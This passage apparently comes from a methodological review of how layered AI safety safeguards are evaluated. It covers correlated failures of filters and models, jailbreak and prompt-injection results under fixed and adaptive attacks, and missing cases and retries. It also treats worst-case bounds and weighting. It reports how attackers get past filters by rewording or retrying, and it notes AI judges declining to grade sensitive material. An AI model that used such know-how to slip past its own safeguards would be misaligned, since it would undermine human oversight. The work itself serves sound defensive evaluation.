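The filter's overall miss rate is 10% in every row. A correlation of 0.5 more than triples the system rate, and it is almost the largest correlation possible here, because the system rate can't exceed the 10% of requests that pass the filter. In general, the system rate is at most the smaller of p1 and p2, and at least p1 + p2 − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). Separate tests establish these limits but not where the system rate falls between them.

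The failures of the model and the filter can be positively correlated even if the two share no weakness. Suppose that each fails 60% of the time, independently, on the easier half of goals, and never on the harder half. Each then fails on 30% of all goals, and the product of the two rates is 9%. But they fail together on 36% of the easier goals, which is 18% of all goals. The correlation is about 0.43, and it comes entirely from differences in difficulty between goals.

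### When two checks fail independently

Doctors face the same problem when they combine diagnostic tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test detected nine of ten cancers. If the errors were independent, counting a positive result on either test would detect 99%. But the patient whose cancer the first test missed also tested negative the second time, so the repeat test detected no more cancers. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%), but the result is consistent with the suspicion that the same errors tend to recur when a test is repeated. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend that analysts who have only separate results repeat the calculation across the range of possible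 correlations. The predicted detection rate falls from 99% with no correlation to 96.8% with a correlation of 0.25, 94.5% with 0.5 and 92.2% with 0.75.

According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, it is reasonable to assume that tests are independent only if they have different biological bases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern in checks on the actions of AI agents. One check applied 174 pattern-matching rules to the text of a proposed action, and the others used language models as judges. The table uses 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, and counts a referral to a human reviewer as a catch.

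| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Product | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the language models, but the sample was too small to establish independence. The rules also had an advantage on most of these actions because developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three collections. The rules missed about 6% of the actions in those two collections and 53% in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas they were not written for. A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to a system. Adding a set of cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three language models had missed.

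Yang's study pairs checks with each other, not with the bare model. Still, a chatbot protected by a language-model filter is probably more like the pair of language models than the mixed pair.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, report a smaller shortfall for two filters that read the model's answers. Alone, the filters reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% on average. Multiplying the fractions of attack success that remained after each filter predicts a combined reduction of about 90%, but the measured reduction was 83.7%. The prediction is rough because these are averages over five attacks with many attempts each.

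### Three estimands for a stack of safeguards

The formula requires both failures to refer to the same request. Researchers often attack each safeguard separately instead, with prompts adapted to it, and then compare which goals they reached. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed show that this measures something else. They distinguish three estimands:

| Estimand | What the evaluator does |
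|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attacks each safeguard separately and counts the goals reached past all of them |
| Joint failure | Sends the same prompts to all safeguards and counts the prompts on which all fail |
| Stack residual | Attacks the assembled system and counts the goals reached |

An invented example shows how far the results of separate tests can be from the system's rate. Filters A and B protect a model that answers everything it receives. For each of 100 goals, one wording gets past A but not B, and another gets past B but not A. For 40 of the goals, a third wording gets past both.

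Shared vulnerability is 100%, because each filter can fail on every goal. Joint failure is 0% if the test set contains only wordings that beat only one filter, and 100% if it contains only the 40 that beat both. The stack residual is 40% for an attacker who finds those 40 wordings and 0% for one who doesn't. If B also changed the text before passing it on, wordings that beat both filters separately might stop working, and others might start.

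Someone deploying a system that determined attackers will target needs to know the stack residual. Joint failure is the right quantity to estimate for a stated, fixed population of requests, such as last month's traffic, provided that no safeguard changes the input to another.

### Seven safeguards measured separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities with seven safeguards. Two were filters that detect unusual text, and one was a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify harmful text. Two were probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. The other two were a cautionary system instruction and a method that queries the model on several altered copies of a request and follows the majority of its responses. The main target was Vicuna 7B, and the test set had 100 harmful goals. An automated search attacked the bare model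 and each safeguard separately, in three independent replicates.

The search succeeded on 74% of goals against the bare model, on 3% against the guard model, and on between 65% and 75% with any of the other six safeguards in place. Two runs of the search against the bare model had an average correlation of 0.620 between the goals they reached. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the correlation between the goals reached past each safeguard was similar, ranging from 0.488 to 0.646, so it may not reflect shared blind spots.

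No pair exceeded that baseline by more than 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. Most of the association came from some goals being easier than others, since adjusting for difficulty removed 71% of it. The safeguards therefore don't fail independently, but the experiment gives no evidence that particular combinations of them are responsible.

The test of joint failure used 800 prompts that the searches had produced. One text filter and one probe blocked none of them, so their failures correlated perfectly with each other and with those of the bare model. On Llama 2 7B, the second target, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Its outcomes still had a correlation of 0.965 with the bare model's, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

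Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked assembled stacks of safeguards on Vicuna. The composed rate below is the share of goals for which the separate attacks got past every safeguard in the stack.

| Stack | Composed | Measured | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
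| One probe and the cautionary instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| One text filter and the altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Wherever the stack failed often enough to allow a comparison, the composed rate was lower than the measured rate. Multiplying the six separate rates would have given about 14% instead of the measured 57%, a much larger error. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

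Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between safeguards, but chance variation in the search could explain much of them. Two runs against the bare model each reach 74% of goals, and with a correlation of 0.62, the joint failure formula puts the share of goals reached by both runs at 67%. For two safeguards that do nothing, the composed rate would therefore be 67%, while an attacker would achieve 74%. The gaps for the four pairs are about as large as this 7-point difference. Composed rates are misleading under either explanation, but these results are weak evidence that the safeguards interfere with one another.

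The results for false refusals are much better evidence of interference, because they don't involve a search. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that the model had answered with each safeguard alone. The cautionary instruction and the altered copies change what the model reads, and together they can produce refusals that neither causes alone. On another 400 harmless prompts, the composed refusal rate was 90% and the measured rate was 99.5%.

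When the guard model was used alone, 3% of attacks succeeded and the model refused 26% of the first set of harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the attack success rate by about one percentage point but more than tripled false refusals.

Both targets are small open models from 2023, and the researchers chose Vicuna as their main target because its weak refusals let attacks succeed often enough to study. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the search reached only about 15% of goals without safeguards, and the three estimates of the baseline correlation ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. The stack without the guard model again did worse than its composed rate, 6.3% compared with 1.3%. But the full stack refused every harmless prompt, and the bare model already refused half of the first set, which made that comparison uninformative.

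A correlation is hard to estimate when one component almost never fails, so this method works worst on systems with the strongest defenses. Luo and Han avoided the most capable commercial models partly because attacks on them almost never succeeded in pilot runs. The percentages from Vicuna are therefore a poor guide to current products, though the three estimands remain distinct for any system.

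### The same attacks scored with and without filters

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of models without filters may have overestimated how well attacks work in practice. They ran ten attack methods on seven models, using 417 harmful prompts, and checked the resulting prompts and answers with six filters. The table shows two of the attack methods on two of the models. A pass means the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

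| Model and attack | Harmful answers without a filter | Pass OpenAI's moderation filter | Pass Llama Guard | Pass o3 used as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, attack 1 | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, attack 2 | 42% | 64% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, attack 1 | 66% | 38% | 21% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, attack 2 | 54% | 47% | 21% | 1% |

The pass rates include attempts that the model refused, so they are not system rates. This is why 64% of attempts in the second row could pass OpenAI's filter even though only 42% drew a harmful answer. Xin and colleagues define a successful attack as one that passes the filter and also produces a harmful answer, but their main tables give the two rates separately.

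For attack 1 on Mistral with OpenAI's filter, the separate failure rates of model and filter are almost enough, because they limit the system's rate to between 26% and 28%. For attack 2 on GPT-4 Turbo with the same filter, the system's rate could be anywhere from 1% to 47%. Multiplying the separate rates gives 25%, but the true rate may be much lower. The filter flagged 53% of the answers, and if those were mostly the harmful ones, few harmful answers would have reached the user. A table showing both the filter's decision and the judge's verdict for each attempt would give the true rate.

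At least one published pass rate must be wrong. For another attack on GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard flagged 92% of the prompts, so at most 8% of attempts could have passed, but the published rate is 21%.

The overall conclusion still looks sound for these attacks, since the system's rate can't exceed the filter's pass rate and several filters had low pass rates. The claim that at least one filter detects nearly every attack is less impressive, because one of the six, Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless prompt in a comparison set. Llama Guard flagged 6% of those harmless prompts and o3 flagged 14%, so their low pass rates are better evidence that they can tell attacks from harmless prompts.

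### Fixed and adapted attack sets

Most of the attacks that Xin and colleagues tested had been designed to beat a model, not a filter. A fixed set of such attacks tends to make any filter added later look more effective than it is, because the prompts were selected for working on some model, without removing those that a filter would catch. An attacker who faces the filter discards the prompts it catches and keeps trying.

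Suppose a filter misses 5% of the possible wordings of each harmful request. Testing it on a fixed set with one wording per request would give a miss rate of about 5%. An attacker who can try 20 independent wordings of each request would get at least one past the filter for 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of requests. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often.

Two studies of prompt injection, which hides a harmful instruction in material the model reads, show how much a defence's measured protection can depend on the attack. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that attacks on the Meta-SecAlign defence succeeded in 28.9% of cases on a fixed set and in 94.0% when an attacker had optimised against the defence. Without the defence, the rates were 99.4% and 97.9%, so the protection seen on the fixed set almost disappeared under the optimised attack. But a simpler adaptive attack succeeded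 in only 5.5% of cases, fewer than the fixed set, so the label "adaptive" is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low rates on fixed attacks had rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive ones. To save money, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, which they chose for being vulnerable. This selects cases by outcome, so the rate over all cases would probably be lower.

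Even an attack adapted to a safeguard doesn't set an upper limit on how often that safeguard can fail. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one search adapted to the guard model had a 3% attack success rate. A different kind of search, also adapted to the guard, reached 19% with about a thirtieth as many attempts. One of the text filters blocked every prompt from one type of attack and none from another.

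Evaluators who compare several defences also have to decide whose weaknesses the attacks should target. Luo and Han chose the five attacks that worked best on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They argue that tailoring attacks to defences would introduce its own bias, and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources. A compromise is to give an attacker the same budget against each complete system and let the prompts differ.

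## Cases left out of the count

Whatever attacks an evaluator chooses, some prompts will not yield a usable verdict. The evaluator can count those cases as safe or harmful, try them again, or leave them out. Often the software's default settings determine which of these happens.

### How cases disappear

*Scoring Policy*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its evaluation software Inspect, gives an example of a test with four questions. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on another, and the judge's verdict on the last is unreadable. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, because it counts only the first two questions. The log records the crash and the unreadable verdict, but neither affects the reported accuracy.

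Inspect drops a case from its count for malformed output only if the judge produced that output. When the tested model ignores the required answer format, Inspect marks the answer wrong and keeps the case. This rule is sensible, but the tally of dropped cases can be incomplete. For example, if the evaluator runs a question twice and gets one correct answer and one unreadable verdict from the judge, Inspect's default averaging turns this into one correct answer and no unscored cases.

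By default, Inspect stops the whole test at the first error. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, evaluators can instead set it to tolerate errors in a share of cases, such as 10%. Inspect then leaves those cases unscored and displays a warning. Agents sometimes hang, and the same cases can hang again when the test is restarted. To prevent this, the evaluator can mark the unfinished cases as errors, and the log's status may then read "success". Inspect does not treat reaching a limit on time or on the amount of text as an error, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, so a judge may have to grade whatever the model had written by then.

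Judges can also decline to grade, which is a particular problem in safety tests because the material is sensitive. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model tested by its developers with Claude as the judge. Claude refused to grade two of the six safety prompts, whatever the tested model had answered. The safety average therefore covered only four prompts, and the original report did not show this.

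Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked 25 judges which of two passages from a collection of Covid-19 research was more relevant to a topic. Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of these requests and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, while the other 23 judges declined none. Software that recognises only one provider's refusal code will miss refusals from the others. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that the verdicts are not missing at random, because those on sensitive topics are most likely to be missing.

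Evaluations can also leave out whole systems. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded three flagship models because of their cost and withdrew four more because the providers' free services were too slow. They acknowledge that, as a result, their 25 judges are mostly small and mid-sized models.

### Retries

Many evaluators set their software to repeat a failed call until an answer arrives. This is harmless if the failures are unrelated to the content, as with a brief network fault. But if the failures depend on the content, retrying biases the result and makes the log look complete.

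Suppose a model answers harmfully half the time. Its harmful answers are long, and 40% of them time out, while its harmless answers always arrive. Of 100 calls, 30 return a harmful answer, 50 return a harmless one and 20 time out. Leaving out the timeouts gives a harmful-answer rate of 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%, instead of the true 50%. Retrying each timeout until an answer arrives gives the same 37.5% on average, but the evaluator then has 100 answers and no sign that any calls timed out.

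UK AISI warns that retries can shift the results, because the kinds of input that trigger errors get more chances to succeed. It advises evaluators to check whether the results of retried cases differ significantly from the rest. That check works when the errors affect only some kinds of prompt. In the timeout example it would find no difference, because 37.5% of the answers are harmful in both the retried and first-time groups. An evaluator who also logs the outcome of every first attempt would at least see the 20 timeouts.

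Retrying a blocked call causes a different bias, because filters don't always give the same response to the same request. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that the filter of the Chinese company Moonshot blocked ten identical requests in a row, although two earlier requests with the same prompt had passed. The prompts contained only encyclopedia text. If a filter blocks a harmful request 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, the request has a 20% chance of getting through on a single attempt and a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) if the software allows three retries. The 59% figure is a fair estimate for a user who keeps trying, but it is too high for one who asks once.

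The number of retries can depend on a setting the evaluator never checked. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* mentions two ready-made agents in Inspect. One retries a refused step up to three times by default, and the other doesn't retry it.

### Safe for the system, missing for the model

A blocked call is an observed result for the deployed system. The user asked for something harmful and didn't get it, so the call should be counted as safe unless harmful text reached the user before the filter acted. For the bare model, the outcome is missing, because nobody knows what the model would have written or, if it did respond, what the filter removed.

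| What happened | Deployed system | Bare model |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard blocked the call before any text appeared | Safe | Missing |
| A safeguard sent the request to another model | Judge the answer that the user received | Missing |
| The connection failed and no answer arrived | Missing | Missing |
| The judge declined or gave an unreadable verdict | Missing | Missing |

Counting a connection failure as a safe result could overstate a system's safety. The user receives no harmful answer, but the failure usually comes from the test equipment or a temporary fault, and the user would probably have received an answer at another time.

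*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical safety, measures the complete deployed system, so its main analysis counts a blocked request as disclosing nothing. It reports the number of blocks separately, and an additional analysis leaves them out of the denominator. This gives the answered-only rate, which describes the bare model only if the provider's filter blocks harmful and harmless outcomes equally often.

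An unnoticed filter can make another component look effective. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested three defences on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one type of disguised request, Anthropic's filter returned empty answers for 82% to 93% of prompts, whichever defence was in place. They correctly counted these as refusals, and they point out that the near-zero attack success rates are due to Anthropic's filter.

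When a case is blocked in a test of dangerous capabilities, Inspect normally still scores it, typically as zero. UK AISI notes that this zero is indistinguishable from a genuine failure at the task. Evaluators who want to know what a model could do if someone stole its weights can set Inspect to record each block as an error instead.

Comparisons between providers have the same problem. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This set-up is meant to simulate what a motivated person could do with each, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But a proprietary model's score can include the effect of its provider's filters, so a difference in their scores doesn't show whether a proprietary or an open-weight model has the safer weights.

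### Worst-case bounds

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a system and has no result for 150 of them. Of the remaining 850, 51 draw harmful answers.

| Treatment of the 150 missing cases | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 51 ÷ 850 | 6.0% |
| All counted as safe | 51 ÷ 1,000 | 5.1% |
| All counted as harmful | 201 ÷ 1,000 | 20.1% |

Statisticians call a calculation that leaves out the missing cases a complete-case analysis. It gives the right rate only if the missing cases would have been harmful as often as the observed ones. The limits of 5.1% and 20.1% hold without that assumption, because the true share among the 1,000 prompts can't lie outside them. The economist Charles Manski developed such limits into a general method starting in the late 1980s, and they are now known as Manski's worst-case bounds.

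Let m be the share of cases with a missing outcome and r the rate among the observed cases. Then

lowest possible rate = (1 − m) × r

highest possible rate = (1 − m) × r + m

The distance between the bounds is always m, here 15 percentage points. Sending more prompts doesn't reduce it if the same share goes missing. A 95% confidence interval around the complete-case rate, which allows only for sampling error, would run from about 4.4% to 7.6%. Comparing two systems adds their uncertainties together. If both had the counts above, the difference between their true rates could be anything from −15 to +15 points.

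Bounds this wide often can't settle a question, but evaluators can narrow them, for example by finding out why the cases are missing. If a filter blocked 90 of the 150 before any text appeared, those 90 count as safe for the deployed system, which leaves 60 missing outcomes and bounds of 5.1% and 11.1%. The bounds for the bare model stay at 5.1% and 20.1% until someone runs those 90 prompts without the filter.

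Evaluators can also follow up a random sample of the missing cases. Suppose the 150 are all answers that an automated judge declined to grade. People grade a random 50 of them and find 10 harmful. The best estimate is then that 30 of the 150 are harmful, for an overall rate of 8.1%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the rate is probably between about 6.8% and 10.1%. Grading 50 answers removed about four fifths of the original uncertainty and showed that the complete-case rate of 6.0% was too low.

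If no follow-up is possible, only assumptions can narrow the bounds. An evaluator might assume that missing cases are harmful at least as often as observed ones, which raises the lower bound to 6.0%, or at most three times as often, which reduces the upper bound to 7.8%. Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. It's often more useful to calculate how bad the missing cases would have to be to change the conclusion, and let the reader decide whether that is plausible. If a rival system has a known rate of 8%, the tested system is worse only if at least 30 of its 150 missing cases (20%) are harmful, which is more than three times the rate among the observed ones.

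### When judges decline to grade successful attacks

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated judge declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Of these, 197 came from the most successful of the four attack conditions, and a second judge from another developer classed 152 of the 197 as harmful. The ungraded answers were about as long as the graded ones, and none was a refusal by the tested model. Counting the ungraded answers as safe would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for every defence except the guard model, which blocked nearly everything before it reached the judge.

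The table gives three of the eight results for that attack, each from 300 attempts.

| Defence | Ungraded answers | All counted as safe | All counted as harmful | Graded by the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 66% | 75% | 74% |
| Altered copies of the request | 25 | 58% | 67% | 65% |
| Guard model | 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The guard model keeps its advantage however the ungraded answers are counted. The nine-point advantage of the altered-copies defence is less secure, because its range overlaps by one point with the range for no defence. But the comparison would reverse only if nearly all the ungraded answers were safe without the defence and harmful with it, which is hard to believe.

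Leaving out the ungraded answers would have caused little error here. The published rates imply that, without the guard model, about 72% of the graded answers to this attack were harmful, compared with 77% of the ungraded ones. The large error comes from treating an answer as safe when the grader declined to give a verdict, as a script does if it counts only "harmful" verdicts. Leaving out the ungraded answers would be riskier in an average over several attacks, because those answers came mostly from the attack that worked best.

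The second judge is also imperfect. One of the researchers read the 197 answers without seeing any verdicts and agreed with the second judge on 151 (77%). In a larger set of 618 mostly difficult answers, the researcher rated 494 as harmful, while the automated judges rated 402 as harmful. The true success rates may therefore be higher than the published ones.

### The MLCommons benchmark: from 12,000 prompts to 264

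Cases can also be left out of the count before a test begins. In October 2026, MLCommons published a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's exclusions in unusual detail.

| What they selected | Started with | Kept | Reason for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, by screening on 12 systems | About 12,000 | 825 | See below |
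| Prompts, by two human reviewers | 825 | 264 | Preference for short, direct prompts that suit many attacks |
| Hazard categories | 12 | 11 | Specialised advice needs only a disclaimer to count as safe |
| Attacks | 12 | 11 | The automated judge had a limitation that affected one attack |
| Tested systems | 10 | 8 | The hosting company changed its catalogue |

To pass the screening, a prompt had to draw an unsafe answer from at least two of the 12 systems. Within each hazard category, Maple and colleagues then ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had answered safely and kept the top 75. They wanted truly hazardous prompts that most systems answered safely, so that an attack would have safe behaviour to break down. The reviewers chose 24 of the 75. According to MLCommons, an earlier version of the benchmark had used 1,200 prompts.

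The dropped attack was the only one in its category, so the benchmark has no results for one of its eight attack categories. When an attack method failed to produce a valid prompt, the team substituted one made by another method in the same category. This kept the count complete but changed the mix of attacks.

Across the eight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with the plain prompts to 18.65% with the attacks, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Including the two missing systems could have raised the overall average to about 10 points if both had behaved like the smaller models, or lowered it to about 6 if both had behaved like the larger ones.

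Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to the attack prompts than to the plain prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may have failed to understand some disguised requests, or may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused for that reason. Alternatively, the judge may have failed to decode some harmful answers. They say they can't distinguish between these explanations from their results.

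The screening may also have contributed, although this is an inference, not one of their explanations. It selected prompts whose plain wording had already drawn unsafe verdicts, which would tend to raise the rate for plain prompts more than for reworded attacks. Some of those verdicts may have been false alarms, since the benchmark's own judge did the screening. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, independently each time, about 12% of prompts that never draw an unsafe answer would still collect two or more flags from 12 systems. Regression to the mean would remove some of the excess, and the ranking worked in the opposite direction by removing the prompts that most systems failed. The size of the net effect is therefore unknown, but repeating the comparison with a random sample of the 12,000 prompts would measure it.

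Any such effect would be strongest for a system that had taken part in the screening. Maple and colleagues name the eight tested systems but not the 12 screening systems, so outsiders can't check whether the two groups overlap. The rules for choosing the tested systems exclude models that helped build the attacks or judge the answers, but there is no stated rule about models used for screening.

One tested system, Qwen 2.5 7B, had generated prompts for one of the 11 attacks, which could make it look more vulnerable than it is. Maple and colleagues noticed this only after running the tests. They calculate that dropping this attack would lower Qwen's rate under attack by at most a tenth of the distance between that rate and 100%, or 6 points for a rate of 40%. They say this would not change its grade. But they had also used Qwen and two other models to choose the most effective settings for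 the attacks in general, and the calculation doesn't cover the advantage this gave the attacks against Qwen.

The judge's errors add further uncertainty. On 859 answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. That false-alarm rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag about 38% of a perfectly safe system's answers, twice the rate measured under attack. The labelled answers must therefore have been harder to judge than most. Maple and colleagues don't give separate error rates for plain prompts and attacks, so judge errors could account for part of the 7.57-point gap or of the negative gaps.

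### Intention-to-treat and flow diagrams

Clinical trials lose cases too, because patients stop taking their pills, switch treatments or move away. Under the intention-to-treat principle, researchers analyse every patient as part of the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they took. In the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, an American heart trial of the 1960s and 1970s, about 15% of the patients who took most of their pills died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who didn't. The pills contained no drug, so the patients who took them reliably must have differed in other ways. Comparing only the reliable takers of a real drug with everyone on placebo would have made even a useless drug look effective.

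In a safety evaluation, an intention-to-treat analysis counts every prompt under the system that received it, even if a filter blocked the prompt or another model answered. If a filter fails under heavy load and lets some requests through unchecked, those requests still count, because a company that installs the filter will get its failures as well. The result estimates the effect of having the filter in service, which may be smaller than its effect when it works. A prompt whose answer nobody could judge also stays in the denominator, but its outcome is still missing, so the evaluator needs bounds or a follow-up.

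Medical journals expect trial reports to include a flow diagram from CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a guideline first published in 1996. The diagram shows how many people the researchers considered, excluded, assigned to each group, lost and analysed, with reasons for the exclusions and losses. The table below is a draft equivalent for a safety evaluation. It uses invented counts for the earlier example of 1,000 prompts and adds a run of the same model without its filter.

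| Stage | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate prompts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Removed by screening on earlier models | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Removed by reviewers | 600 | 600 |
| **Prompts sent** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Blocked before any text appeared | 90 | 0 |
| No answer after two retries | 25 | 10 |
| Judge declined or gave an unreadable verdict | 35 | 60 |
| Judged harmless | 799 | 837 |
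| Judged harmful | 51 | 93 |
| **Lowest and highest possible rate** | **5.1% to 11.1%** | **9.3% to 16.3%** |

If we leave out the missing cases and count blocked calls as safe, the rates are 5.4% with the filter and 10.0% without it. But the worst-case ranges overlap, so these counts alone don't prove that the filter helped. Most of the missing outcomes in the table are answers that the judge didn't grade. People could read and grade all 95 of them in a day or so, which would narrow the ranges.

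A full report would add the number of prompts that needed a retry, the outcomes of the first attempts, and any systems the evaluators planned to test but didn't. Maple and colleagues publish much of this for the MLCommons benchmark, but they don't say how many of the 12,000 prompts didn't produce two unsafe answers, how many attack prompts they replaced, or how many calls ended without an answer.

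## Statistical corrections for selected samples

A flow diagram shows how many cases an evaluation lost. Survey statistics, epidemiology and econometrics offer several ways to estimate what the rate would have been without those losses. Some work only if the evaluator recorded the features that determined which cases were counted. Others allow for unrecorded features but need stronger assumptions.

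### Inverse probability weighting

Suppose an AI company receives 100,000 requests in a week, and a risk score puts 2,000 in a high band and the rest in a low band. Reviewers read the answers to a random half of the high band and a random 1% of the low band.

| Band | Requests | Answers reviewed | Found harmful | Weight | Weighted harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
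| Low | 98,000 | 980 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,980 | 202 | | 600 |

Of the reviewed answers, 10.2% are harmful, but half of all reviewed answers come from a band that makes up only 2% of requests. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of review. A low-band answer had a 1% chance, so it counts as 100 answers. The estimate is then 600 harmful answers out of 100,000, or 0.6%.

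Let π be a case's chance of entering the count. As before, R is 1 if the case is in the count and Y is 1 if the answer is harmful. For a population of N cases,

weighted rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (R × Y ÷ π)

A case sampled with probability π gets a weight of 1 ÷ π, so on average it counts once. The estimator is therefore unbiased if the probabilities are right, but it can be imprecise. In the example, two low-band answers account for a third of the estimate, and if the reviewers had found four, the estimate would have been 0.8%.

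*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. The system is more likely to sample posts with more views and higher risk scores, and a small constant added to the score keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. The score affects only which posts are sampled, so a worse score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. A language model then labels the sampled posts. Dobi and colleagues measure the model's error rates on posts sampled the same way, because its errors may be more common on risky posts.

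*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies a simpler form of weighting to safety tests. For each category of harm, it multiplies the share of requests that a model did not refuse by how common that category is in real use. This corrects the mix of categories but not the mix of prompts within each category. If a benchmark's fraud prompts are more devious than ordinary requests about fraud, the weighted rate will still be too high.

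Evaluators can also weight answers. In importance sampling, they draw answers from an altered distribution in which harmful ones are more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate small probabilities of harmful answers to particular requests. Rewriting a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is weak evidence about other wordings. Weighting the answers doesn't correct for how the evaluator chose the prompts.

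### Prompts that had no chance of inclusion

Weighting requires overlap, meaning that every case in the target population had some chance of being counted. If π is zero for a case, its weight of 1 ÷ π is undefined, and there is no observed answer to weight. Suppose a test set contains only English prompts, 2% of which draw harmful answers, while 30% of the product's traffic is in other languages. The overall rate of harmful answers would be 1.4% if the system never gave them in those other languages and 31.4% if it always did. The test results would be the same in both cases, so no weighting of the English prompts can distinguish between them.

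Test sets built from an earlier model's failures have this problem. In the earlier example with systems A and B, a prompt from A's weak half had a 40% chance of entering the list, and a prompt from the other half had no chance. Weighting each of the 200 kept prompts by 2.5 makes them represent all 500 prompts in A's weak half, where B fails 20% of the time. The weights provide no information about the other 500, so B's failure rate over all 1,000 prompts could be anything from 10% to 60%.

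*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) measured how far two public collections of harmful prompts are from ordinary use. Prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 for text similarity with one another, but about 0.06 with a sample of 9,089 real chatbot queries. The study concludes that finding no failures on a benchmark supports no conclusion about deployment without an assumption that links the two. Low similarity doesn't prove that there is no overlap, though. The benchmarks may also be closer to real attacks than to ordinary queries, but no large public collection of real attack traffic exists to test this.

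A related problem arises in adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Intervention* recommends weighting each answer by the inverse of the probability that its question was chosen. This can work only if the choice is partly random, because if the test always picks the most informative question, the other questions have no chance of being chosen at that step. The chapter also warns that reweighting old results cannot help once the model's responses change.

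Weighting works nearly as badly when a case's chance of selection is close to zero as when it is zero. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to predict the quality of one chatbot configuration's answers from another's logged answers. They weighted each logged answer by how much more likely the new configuration was to write it than the original. On 4,961 prompts, the weighted estimates ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge gave the right order about 94% of the time.

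A low effective sample size, calculated as (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights), is the usual warning sign that a few cases dominate. This sign was absent because Landesberg and Narayan adjusted the weights until the effective sample size exceeded 80% of the actual sample size. But for configurations that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers resembled what the new configuration typically writes. Effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread over the available answers, so it does not show which kinds of answer are missing.

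### Doubly robust estimation

Evaluators often have a cheap prediction for every case as well as reliable labels for some of them. A doubly robust estimator combines the two. If m is the predicted outcome for a case,

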